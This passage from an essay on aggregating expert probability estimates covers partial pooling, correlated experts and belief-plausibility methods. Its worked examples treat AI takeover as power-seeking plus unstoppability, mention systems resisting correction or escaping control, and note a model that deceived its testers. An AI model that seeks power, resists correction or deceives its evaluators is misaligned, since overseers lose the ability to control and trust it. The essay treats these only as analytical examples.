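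Most of the rest probably comes from the decision maker's prior. Wilson and colleagues don't state which prior produced the 0.30, but the uniform prior they suggest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. If it is entered into the normal formula as an extra group, it gets about 13% of the weight and raises the pooled value to just over 0.30. This split is approximate because the beta distribution is lopsided at low probabilities, which also pushes the result up a little.

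A different prior can change the answer a lot. A decision maker who thinks pumps rarely fail might start with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%. If she hears the same ten experts and uses the same hyperparameters, she ends up at about 15%, half the published figure. Wilson and colleagues also tested sensitivity to the prior, using prior means from 0.05 to 0.5 and values of a_W and a_B from 2 to 200. The reconciled probability stayed fairly close to the prior mean when the prior sample sizes were small, but the prior hardly mattered when they were large.

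The hyperparameters largely determine how much weight the decision maker gives the experts. With a small n_B, she expects groups to stray far from the overall value, so she learns little about that value from two groups. In principle she can learn n_B from the answers, but two groups give her only one comparison. Even her estimate of n_W barely changes, although all ten answers contribute to it. The standard deviation in the group of eight is about 6 points, compared with about 15 expected under the model. Answers that close together would suggest an n_W of about 75, but the chosen gamma distribution is so concentrated around 10 that the estimate rises only to about 12.

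The schools example suggested that the data determine how much to pool, which is true with dozens of groups. When an expert panel splits into only two or three camps, the analyst has to make most of that decision. She can at least publish her hyperparameters and show how the results change under different ones, as Wilson and colleagues did.

The pump example also can't show whether reading the rationales helped. Everyone in the first group gave at least 0.33 and everyone in the second gave at most 0.11, so an analyst could have split the panel at that gap without reading any rationales and got the same two groups and the same result. Rationales would make a difference if people with the same reasons gave very different numbers, or if people with different reasons gave the same number.

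### The tests so far

Wilson and colleagues tested a related model on two sets of data about quantities with known answers. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for a quantity such as a leakage rate. The model rescales these figures using the decision maker's prior and takes log-odds. It then applies the normal hierarchy to the medians and a similar hierarchy to the logarithms of the distances from each median to the other two percentiles. Using logarithms keeps the three figures in order. The output is a full probability distribution for the quantity.

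The smaller test uses the dam erosion study and its 11 seed questions. The 11 experts were seven engineering consultants, two utility engineers and two academics. Because their rationales weren't available, Wilson and colleagues grouped them by occupation. They set all the gamma hyperparameters to 2 and used a uniform prior over the range the experts considered plausible.

They measured performance by the log-score, the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the true value. Higher is better, and a forecaster who is confidently wrong scores very badly. The best individual expert scored −2.78 and the worst −8.14. An equally weighted average of the experts' distributions scored −1.70, and the reconciled distribution scored −0.68, so the reconciled distribution typically gave the true value nearly three times as much density as the equally weighted average did.

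That is a big improvement, but it comes from 11 questions put to one panel, and the grouping may have contributed little to it. All of the experts' intervals were too narrow and often missed the true value. The reconciled intervals were much wider and contained the true value about as often as they should. Wilson and colleagues don't report a run of the same model without groups, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from grouping experts by occupation and how much from widening the intervals.

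The larger test suggests that the rest of the model can do well without groups. Wilson and colleagues applied it to 45 studies collected by Delft University of Technology, which contain over 7,000 expert distributions on subjects from nuclear safety to banking and volcanoes. They used no groups, to see how the method performs without being tailored to each study. They then compared its log-scores with those of three alternatives.

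| Alternative | Probability that the reconciled distribution has the higher mean log-score |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen expert | 0.9999 |
| Equal weights | 0.9990 |
| The classical method | 0.6607 |

The first two results are about as clear as results from 45 studies can be. The third amounts to odds of about two to one, which is weak evidence of an advantage. The classical method was also at a disadvantage because it chooses its weights to maximise a different score. Matching it without using seed questions to weight experts would still be an achievement.

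Wilson and colleagues call the Delft results a conservative estimate of the method's performance because they assume grouping would improve it. That assumption may be true, but the results can't support it. A good grouping would presumably help, while a bad one might give half the weight to two people who are wrong.

It is also unclear how much of this success would carry over to probabilities of catastrophe. Much of the method's advantage on the dam questions seems to come from widening intervals that were too narrow, but an AI researcher who answers "5%" gives no interval. The event model produces a single probability, though its only worked example is the pump, which has no outcome to score the estimate against.

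None of these exercises tests the central proposal, because none groups experts by their rationales and checks the pooled result against what happened. Wilson and colleagues had no data from a probabilistic Delphi study. They say a full evaluation will require using the method in new studies, and no such study seems to have appeared since. The case for grouping by rationale therefore rests on the argument about correlated judgements and on good results for a hierarchical model that didn't use rationales.

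### What the pooled probability stands for

The developers of these models interpret the results cautiously. Wilson and colleagues quote Albert and colleagues as describing the result as the true parameter "or more realistically" a parameter that represents the experts' agreement. Hartley and French likewise describe it as the experts' agreement given the decision maker's prior. For continuous quantities, Wilson and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of the distribution of opinion among experts, but they caution that this holds only as the number of experts becomes large, because the decision maker's prior has more influence when the panel is small.

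They also consider it desirable that the variance of the reconciled distribution would not shrink to zero if the number of experts grew without limit. In simpler Bayesian models, a decision maker who consults a thousand experts can end up almost certain of a leakage rate that each of them is unsure about. With this model, she ends up about as unsure as they are, which is surely more sensible when the experts have all read the same evidence.

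But the event model is an odd way to estimate the opinion of a population. If the organisers of the pump exercise surveyed thousands more engineers, and four-fifths of them still reasoned like the first group and the group means stayed the same, the average opinion would remain 0.35. The reconciled probability would fall below 0.30, because the small group would have enough members for the model to give it almost the same weight as the large one. More data would move the result further from what the typical engineer believes. A mean or a median is better for reporting typical opinion.

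The stronger reason to use the model is to estimate whether the event will happen. If the experts' probabilities centre on the true one, as Wilson and colleagues assume, it makes sense to weight groups more equally, because each line of reasoning is a separate attempt at the truth and repeating it doesn't make it much more accurate. If four schools of thought approach AI risk differently, and their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, their average should be more accurate than any one of them chosen at random.

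Even then, the model averages judgements and doesn't add up the evidence behind them. The earlier decision maker starts at 2% and doubles her odds whenever an expert sounds alarmed. Suppose ten experts also start at 2%, each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, and each reports 3.9%. If she knows the ten pieces are independent, she should go to 95%. Apart from the effect of her prior, a hierarchical model of the ten answers will give her something near 4%, because it treats each answer as a noisy reading of the same probability. Partial pooling can stop a popular argument from being counted too often within an average, but it can't identify when ten modest answers together are reason for alarm.

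## The case for discounting shared reasoning

Ten experts who each move from 2% to 3.9% may all be relying on one piece of evidence or on ten separate pieces, and most real panels are probably somewhere in between. People who favour discounting try to estimate how much of a panel's evidence is distinct and weight the panel only for that evidence. Unlike an average, a discounted sum of evidence can be higher than the highest individual answer.

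### The effective number of experts

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) developed a model for combining experts' distributions that allows for dependence among them, and found the result quite sensitive to that dependence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the precision of their combined information "tend to be remarkably low".

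The simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their mean contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The mean of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

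k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, k approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. With r at 0.3, a hundred experts count as about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,321 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last group of experts is the same size as the group that answered AI Impacts' question about future AI advances. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 respondents to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent expert, while adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar result and concluded that we need either methods that model the dependence or training that makes experts' opinions more independent.

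The correlation in the formula is between errors, not answers. Two good weather forecasters agree on most days because both are right, and their agreement is no reason to discount them.

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for the probability of an event. In his model each expert's log-odds follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the event will happen. Write L₀ for the log-odds that the experts and the decision maker all started from and Lᵢ for expert i's answer. If the experts are well calibrated and equally good, the pooled log-odds are

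L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀)/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two experts' log-odds once the outcome is fixed. Each expert's evidence is the distance she has moved from the starting point. The formula adds up those distances and then shrinks the total. For the ten experts who started at 2% and said 3.9%, it gives these results:

| Correlation | Effective number | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
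| 0 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.9% |

So an analyst who can't tell a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3 can't tell 44% from 12%.

The starting point matters even more. Suppose all 1,321 researchers had answered 5%, their actual median, and that r is 0.3, so that they count as 3.3 experts. If they all started at 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about five, and the pooled probability is 71%. If they all started at 20%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, and the pooled probability is 0.14%. Any average would be 5% in both cases. An analyst who has only the final probabilities has to guess where people started, and it's doubtful that AI researchers had a common starting point. I don't think a one-shot survey can solve this problem.

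Kahn also tested the model on simulated forecasts from ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked well when they were, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Plain averages did significantly worse than the model at low correlations and about as well once the correlation reached 0.5. The test favoured the model, because the simulated experts fitted its assumptions exactly. Even so, the results suggest that someone who thinks AI researchers' errors are strongly correlated loses little by taking a plain average instead of using the model.

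### How dependent experts are in practice

Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophes, but the Delft collection contains thousands of expert judgements about quantities with known values. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, used it to look for dependence between a single expert's errors on different questions and between the errors of different experts. Dependence between experts was more prevalent, and in the studies where it occurred, models that included it produced better forecasts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cite the same research for the finding that very few experts have large error correlations between questions, which is compatible with dependence between different experts.

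More recently, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured the dependence between experts using 40 panels with 698 experts. The analysis recorded where each true value fell in each expert's own distribution. If the true value falls near the 90th percentile for everyone on a panel, they have all guessed too low. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, a panel would count as at most 2.6 independent experts, however large it was, and a panel of 17, about the average size, would count as 2.3.

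Cooke calls this a moderate tendency to cluster, though statistical tests rejected independence for most experts. Experts were much less dependent on one another in whether their 90% intervals contained the true value. The effect of dependence on performance was mixed. Panels whose members disagreed more about whether a value was high or low tended to have better statistical accuracy, but their averaged estimates had larger percentage errors.

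Using the Delft figure of 0.39 in Kahn's formula for AI catastrophes would be rash, because the figure comes from panels that estimated measurable quantities in their own fields, and it describes percentiles, not log-odds. AI researchers have much less data and rely more on argument, which could easily make their errors more correlated. But the Delft figure makes it hard to believe that r is close to zero.

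Experts may also be dependent even when they give different reasons. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model the correlation between two judges using five factors, including how reliable the judges are and how they weight the cues. They found that the correlation between the cues was central. If one AI researcher relies on benchmark scores and another on investment, their rationales look different, but their estimates will tend to rise together because the two indicators do.

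### Ten copies and ten checks

Philosophers have debated the same problem, mostly without algebra. In a 2001 paper on how laypeople should choose between experts, Alvin Goldman argued that a follower who would believe whatever a guru said, true or not, adds no evidence to the guru's word. Jennifer Lackey replied that a belief that depends on a source can still count as evidence, because people can rely on a source while judging for themselves whether to trust it.

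In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks what a non-expert should think when three experts disagree with two. He proposes that it matters whether, before the experts reached their conclusions, we should have expected them to agree. If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief should count only as much as one person's belief.

Suppose someone publishes an argument that advanced AI systems will resist correction. Ten researchers repeat it because they trust the author, and ten others check it step by step. Assume the argument was initially as likely to be sound as flawed, and that a careful reader endorses a sound argument 90% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. If the author was as careful as those readers, its publication alone makes the odds 3 to 1 that the argument is sound, a probability of 75%.

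If an argument has a 75% chance of being sound, agreement from ten people who copied it leaves that chance at 75%, because they would have agreed either way. But there is only a 26% chance that ten people who checked the argument would all endorse it. If they do, each endorsement triples the odds that the argument is sound, making it almost certainly sound.

Ten experts who each check the same argument are not ten independent experts on catastrophe. Suppose a decision maker should put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if the argument is sound and 2% if it is flawed. If she is 75% confident that it is sound, her estimate should be 15.5%. Ten experts who repeat the argument without checking it should leave that estimate unchanged, while ten who check it and find it sound should raise it to about 20%. More checkers can't raise it further, because none of them has brought new evidence about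 the danger. Lackey is therefore right that the checkers' agreement is worth something, but Goldman's worry still applies to most of the weight they would get from a headcount.

In a survey, the copiers and the checkers could give the same number and the same reason, so an analyst who groups experts by stated reason would put all twenty together. To separate them, she would have to ask, for example, whether they had looked for a flaw and what they would have done if they had found one.

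### Evidence in overlapping pieces

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models what an explanation adds to a probability by comparing what happens when experts report only their beliefs with what happens when they also explain them. Earlier work, such as *Combining Overlapping Information*, had studied experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

Evidence comes in pieces, each held by a particular set of experts. With three experts there are seven possible pieces: one for each expert alone, one for each pair and one for all three. An expert's signal is the sum of the pieces she holds. Given the outcome, the pieces are independent, so two signals are correlated only through the pieces they share. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the signals are normally distributed and equally informative, that any two experts share the same fraction r of their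 information, and that all experts start from the same prior.

The experts report in turn, and each of them sees all the earlier reports. Call the average shift in log-odds from one expert's full signal one unit of evidence. If the experts report only beliefs, expert t can work out the total signal behind each earlier report but not the pieces in it. The best she can do is give each of the t signals, including her own, a weight of

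1/(1 + (t − 1)r)

The combined evidence is then t/(1 + (t − 1)r) units, which is the effective number of experts again.

If everyone also gives a rationale, expert t can see which pieces have come up before. She sets those aside and adds the new ones at full strength. The first expert contributes one unit, and each later expert t contributes

(1 − r)^(1 + (t − 2)α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly new experts run out of new information. As the number of experts grows, the total approaches

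1 + (1 − r)/(1 − (1 − r)^α)

If r and α are both 0.5, the limit is 1/0.5, or 2 units, without rationales and 1 + 0.5/(1 − √0.5), or about 2.7 units, with them.

| Experts | Total from beliefs alone | New evidence from the latest expert | Total with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 2.63 |
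| No limit | 2.00 | 0 | 2.71 |

The second row shows where the gain comes from. Two experts who share half their information hold 1.5 units between them, but someone who sees only their beliefs gets 1.33. If both experts sound alarmed, that person can't tell whether they are reacting to the piece they share or whether each has separate evidence for alarm.

For a decision maker who starts at 2%, with each unit doubling the odds, the two limits correspond to 7.5% and 11.8%. The difference is modest but depends heavily on α. When α is 1, the new information from each additional expert shrinks so fast that rationales only make the total approach the same limit sooner. When α is close to 0, the experts share one common core and each adds something new, so a hundred of them provide about 50 units with rationales but only 2 without. Rationales make no difference if r is 0, because there is no shared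 reasoning to remove, or if r is 1, because nothing is left after removing it.

It seems plausible that AI researchers share a core of well-known arguments. It's much less clear that each researcher also has evidence no one else has, and the respondents who had barely thought about extinction presumably have very little of it.

These results are theorems about ideal reasoners, and they assume that a rationale reveals exactly which information an expert used. A sentence or two in a survey comment box won't reveal that. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, warn that even the experts may not know the sources of correlation. An expert may sincerely cite a recent experiment when her estimate actually comes from a book she read ten years ago.

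Good rationales also take effort to write. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much her report improves the forecast of a supervisor, who commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. The payments depend on the outcome, which is a problem when the outcome might be human extinction, but they also discuss a version for questions whose answers never become known.

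### Content and labels

The overlapping-information model and the Bayesian Delphi both need experts' rationales. The overlapping-information model uses the content of a rationale to determine what to count, while the Bayesian Delphi uses it only to assign the expert to a group.

Suppose three experts each start with a 2% probability of catastrophe. All three accept the same argument, which doubles the odds, and each has also made a separate discovery that doubles them again. Each therefore reports 7.5%, which is four times the starting odds.

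| Treatment of the three answers | Factor applied to the starting odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average them | 4 | 7.5% |
| Discount them with r = 0.5 | 8 | 14% |
| Count each piece of evidence once | 16 | 25% |
| Treat them as independent | 64 | 57% |

The third row is correct because there is one shared argument and three discoveries, each worth a factor of two. The usual discount removes too much because it uses only the totals. An analyst who grouped the experts by their main argument would put all three in one group and, leaving aside the prior, end up at about 7.5%.

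If the three experts had instead made no discoveries, and the shared argument alone justified a fourfold update, they would still report 7.5%, but that figure would now be correct. Grouping therefore works well only if the members of a group have nothing to add to their shared argument. The reported probabilities are the same either way, so only a close reading of the rationales can distinguish the two cases.

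This is a good argument for using the content of rationales, but it gives the analyst a lot of work. She has to split each rationale into pieces, match the pieces across experts and decide how strongly each one bears on the outcome. Hartley and French mention critics who would go further and stop combining experts' probabilities altogether. The experts would instead share all their information, agree on a single body of evidence and apply Bayes' theorem to it item by item. That removes double counting completely if people can agree on the strength of each item, but for AI catastrophe they mostly can't. Two researchers may both know that a model deceived its testers in an experiment, but one may think this doubles the odds of catastrophe while the other thinks it changes nothing.

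### Asking respondents to predict the others' answers

Shared information may be detectable without rationales. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, Palley and Soll (2019) ask people for both their own belief and what they expect the crowd to believe, then use an algorithm to infer from the two answers what information is shared and what is new.

A simplified example shows why discounting shared reasoning can work. Suppose a survey asks what share of AI companies will weaken their safety rules by 2030. Every respondent has read the same report, which points to 10%, and has made private enquiries. Each gives the report and her own findings equal weight. If the private findings average 30%, the average answer is 20%.

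The analyst then asks the respondents to predict the average answer. Each knows that the others have read the report but doesn't know what they found privately, so she uses her own estimate as her best guess of their private findings. Those estimates average 20%, so the average prediction is halfway between 10% and 20%, or 15%. Because the answers are higher than the predictions, the analyst can infer that the shared report is pulling the answers down. If the analyst knows that respondents used equal weights, she can recover the 10% and the 30% exactly. With hundreds of respondents who made independent enquiries, the best estimate is close to 30%, because the report is only one piece of evidence but makes up half of the plain mean.

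An AI survey could easily include such a question, and it would work even for respondents who refuse to write a rationale. But it relies on people knowing what their colleagues know. If respondents assume that everyone thinks as they do, there will be no gap between their predictions and their answers, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that there is nothing to correct. For a one-off event, the analyst would also need to decide whether to average the private evidence, as in this example, or add it up.

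### The reply from partial pooling

Defenders of partial pooling can say that their method already discounts shared reasoning. Wilson and colleagues' model treats the answers within a group as correlated, and a group's weight depends on its effective number of experts.

Grouping is also practical, because a panel of 272 people has 36,856 pairs and nobody could specify a correlation for each. Hartley and French use groups instead of pairwise correlations to offset the overconfidence that comes from treating dependent experts as independent. On the Delft data, their grouped model gave medians similar to those of Cooke's classical method but wider uncertainty ranges. It had better statistical accuracy, but its forecasts were less informative. The model also corrected each expert's past overconfidence, so the improvement in accuracy can't be attributed to grouping alone.

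The reply addresses false precision and the complaint that a popular argument gains weight just because many experts repeat it. It should probably satisfy someone whose only objection to a plain mean is that it gives every expert equal weight.

The model corrects less for overlap between groups. One expert might fear that AI systems will escape human control and another that terrorists will use them to build a weapon, while both assume that AI will soon outperform the best human scientists. The analyst would put these experts in different groups, and the model would treat the groups as separate estimates of the overall value. The model also does not distinguish experts within a group who copied an argument from those who checked it. The simple discount formula has the same two faults, since it uses a single correlation for every pair of experts.

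Even with this reply, partial pooling is still a method of averaging. A different correlation among the three experts with separate discoveries would change the weight their 7.5% gets against the other groups and the prior, but it wouldn't move the 7.5% towards 25%.

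## The case for keeping the groups apart

Some researchers would sort experts by their reasoning, as in the Bayesian Delphi, but report each group's estimate separately. Much of the argument for this comes from climate science, where experts have disagreed about how the climate works as well as how warm it will get. Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that combining them is rarely appropriate. He suggests looking for strategies that can be adapted as people learn more, or using scenarios to bound the problem. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan likewise prefers to show the range of judgments. He warns that if experts use very different models of the science, a combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks.

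### Averages that describe nobody's view

Suppose half of a panel expects machines to outperform people at every task around 2030, and the other half expects this around 2100. The mean is 2065, when neither half expects it to happen. A combined probability distribution would represent the panel more accurately because it would have two humps, but readers who see only its mean won't know that the panel is split.

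The problem is harder to spot when the question is whether something will happen at all. Suppose two researchers split the risk of an AI takeover into two steps.

| | AI system tries to take power | It succeeds if it tries | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average of each step | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both researchers say 9%, but an analyst who averages their probabilities for each step and then multiplies the averages gets 25%. Morgan says that analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a nonlinear model, and multiplying two uncertain inputs is about the simplest such model. Averaging the final answers would give 9%, but it would hide that the researchers disagree about almost everything.

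Morgan also chooses experts differently from AI Impacts. His panels are meant to include every major perspective in a field, not a representative sample of its members, so a plain mean of their estimates would partly reflect whom he invited.

Bringing experts together can also hide disagreement. Morgan reports in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that consensus judgments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may often be narrower than those individual scientists give when interviewed alone. He advises the IPCC to question its authors individually before they work on a joint judgment. The organisers of a Delphi study could similarly publish the first-round estimates by group.

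### Belief and plausibility

A report can keep the groups apart and still combine their estimates without averaging, by using the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory replaces a single probability with two figures. Belief measures how much of the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how much of the evidence is consistent with it.

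Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference between belief and plausibility with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could have stars too. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. If you had seen every side, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

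Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, used a version of this theory to combine the views of 16 leading American climate scientists whom Morgan and Keith had interviewed for a 1995 paper. The question was climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. For decades the standard range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C.

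Ha-Duong divided the scientists into four schools of thought:

- Three gave some probability to cooling and some to warming well above 6°C.
- Four ruled out cooling but allowed warming above 8°C.
- Eight ruled out both extremes.
- One was certain that the answer lay between 0 and 1.5°C.

Within a school, the method assumes that everyone is reliable but that they may share evidence. If two members have evidence for the same range of temperatures, the method keeps the stronger weight instead of adding the two. This prevents double counting, but it can discard information. Three separate discoveries supporting the same outcome would count only as much as the strongest one.

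Between schools, the method assumes that at least one school is right, without saying which. An outcome has strong belief only if every school supports it, and it has low plausibility only if every school more or less rules it out. If pl₁ to pl_K are the plausibilities that K schools give an outcome, the combined plausibility is

1 − (1 − pl₁) × … × (1 − pl_K)

For warming above 4.5°C, the first two schools had plausibilities of 0.48 and 0.26, and the other two had practically zero. The formula gives 1 − 0.52 × 0.74, or about 0.61.

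| Climate sensitivity | Average of the 16 experts | Belief, by schools | Plausibility, by schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | 23% | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 4.5°C | 65% | 0 | 1 |
| Above 4.5°C | 11% | 0 | 0.61 |

Averaging the experts' estimates makes severe warming look fairly unlikely, while grouping them into schools makes it look quite possible. Ha-Duong notes that research published after the interviews also found values above 4.5°C rather plausible. This supports the method only slightly. The method also gave values below 1.5°C a plausibility of 1 because a single expert was certain of them, and later research made those values look very unlikely. A range from 0 to 1 includes every possible probability, so it is uninformative.

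The result no longer depends on how many experts belong to each school, as Ha-Duong intended, but it depends heavily on how many schools there are. Merging the first two schools cuts the plausibility of warming above 4.5°C from 0.61 to 0.15. Because the combined plausibility can only rise as schools are added, ten schools that each gave an outcome a plausibility of 0.1 would produce a combined plausibility of 0.65.

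Ha-Duong also grouped the experts into schools by the shape of their answers instead of their reasons, as a heuristic to illustrate the method. He suggests that better groupings could come from interview transcripts, co-authorship records, or the experts themselves.

The method also handles ordinary probabilities poorly, and these are mostly what AI surveys collect. For the results in the table, Ha-Duong first converted each expert's probabilities into the vaguest set of beliefs that would lead someone to bet at those odds. Without that step, members of a school who gave different probabilities largely contradicted each other. The contradictions among the school of eight were so strong that it dropped out of the calculation, and the combined belief in a sensitivity below 1.5°C came to 0.79, mostly reflecting the view of one expert out of 16. Ha-Duong calls the method useless, or at least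 highly unstable, when applied to unconverted probabilities.

### What AI surveys would need to ask

Lohn proposes that policymakers ask AI experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, in addition to the usual question about probability. Whatever is left over after those two answers about evidence represents ignorance.

In one study, a group of AI sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe.

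| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability is the first column divided by the sum of the first two. In these invented figures, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. Knowing that would help researchers decide which evidence to look for. But Lohn doesn't claim that the groups think this way, and experts may find it no easier to quantify their ignorance than the probability of catastrophe.

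The split also has a large effect on any combined figure. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The usual rule for combining independent experts gives a belief of 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but 4.2% if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Existing surveys didn't ask experts which of these they meant.

Ha-Duong's rule for combining schools doesn't help much. If neither the sceptics nor the concerned group admits any ignorance, it gives a belief of 0.025% and a plausibility of 25.1%, which is hardly more informative than reporting the groups' estimates of 0.1% and 25% side by side. With the ignorance in Lohn's example, the belief is practically zero and the plausibility rises to 99.9%. I doubt a minister could do much with a range that wide.

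### Scenarios and branches

In 2003 Petri Tapio, a Finnish futures researcher, used a more practical method, the disaggregative Delphi, to study the future of Finnish transport and its carbon emissions. He grouped the final answers by cluster analysis rather than averaging them, then turned each cluster into a scenario, using the respondents' arguments to explain how that future might come about. A panel of AI experts might produce one scenario in which progress slows and regulators catch up, and another in which companies automate their own research and lose control of the results.

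Scenarios like these are easier to plan for than an average, but Morgan thinks they tend to make people overconfident. Adding detail to a story makes it feel more likely even though it becomes less likely, and people find it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome. He proposes bounding analysis instead, in which the analyst lists every development that could make a quantity high and every development that could make it low, then has critics repeatedly challenge both lists. For AI risk, this would at least keep people from mistaking four vivid clusters for the full range of possibilities.

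Earthquake engineers keep rival interpretations apart until near the end of a hazard study, then combine them. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) was set up partly in response, and in 1997 it published a procedure that the nuclear industry still uses in updated form. Experts acting as proponents argue for a particular model of faults or ground shaking, while evaluators must consider every defensible model, including ones they would never have proposed. The evaluators then weight the branches of a logic tree, each representing one technical interpretation. In the most elaborate studies, the organisers also weight the evaluators, normally equally.

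Unlike in an opinion survey, a model doesn't gain weight just because it has many supporters. Morgan describes a similar approach in toxicology, where John Evans and colleagues used probability trees to ask health experts how likely each of several rival models was to correctly describe the biology behind cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde.

Suppose that Researcher A gives the first step a probability of 90% because of an argument that training tends to produce systems that seek power. Researcher B gives the second step 90% because of an argument that nobody could stop a system much smarter than people. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 90% if the argument for it is right and 10% if the argument is wrong.

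| Power-seeking argument | Unstoppability argument | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81% |
| Right | Wrong | 9% |
| Wrong | Right | 9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% |

A decision maker who gives each argument an independent, even chance of being right should weight each row by a quarter, which makes her probability of takeover 25%. This figure, which looked like an arithmetical mistake earlier, makes sense here. Neither researcher accepts both arguments, so a survey of the two would leave out the most dangerous possibility, that both arguments are right.

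The 25% estimate is right only if both arguments can be true together. If accepting one were a good reason to reject the other, only the middle rows would remain and the estimate would be 9%. Someone has to read the arguments to decide which case holds, because no pooling formula can determine it. The approach also leaves room for disagreement, since people who disagree about catastrophe will often disagree about how likely each argument is to be right.

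*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, uses a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that means are misleading when the steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Similarly, three of the four rows in the table above are below 10%. But a decision maker who gives the rows equal weight and has to bet today should still bet at 25%. She can use the spread to judge how valuable it would be to find out which arguments are right before she bets.

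### Are the estimates worth using at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and object to the probability estimates themselves. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a forecaster could justify her estimate to a sceptic only with a trusted model or a good forecasting record. Astronomers partly rely on such a model for asteroid impacts, but none exists for AI.

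Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't help us judge estimates of rare risks, even in principle. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but this hardly affects their score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

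Critics of pooling don't think it corrects for bias, because most forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The critics conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers.

This is a strong objection to treating 5% or 16% as a measured risk. It also applies to separate figures for each group, because four guesses are no better founded than one. It doesn't apply to the reasoning behind the guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods. But when they read the rationales from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, they found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. If they are right about that, grouping experts by rationale would mean grouping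 them by their speculations.

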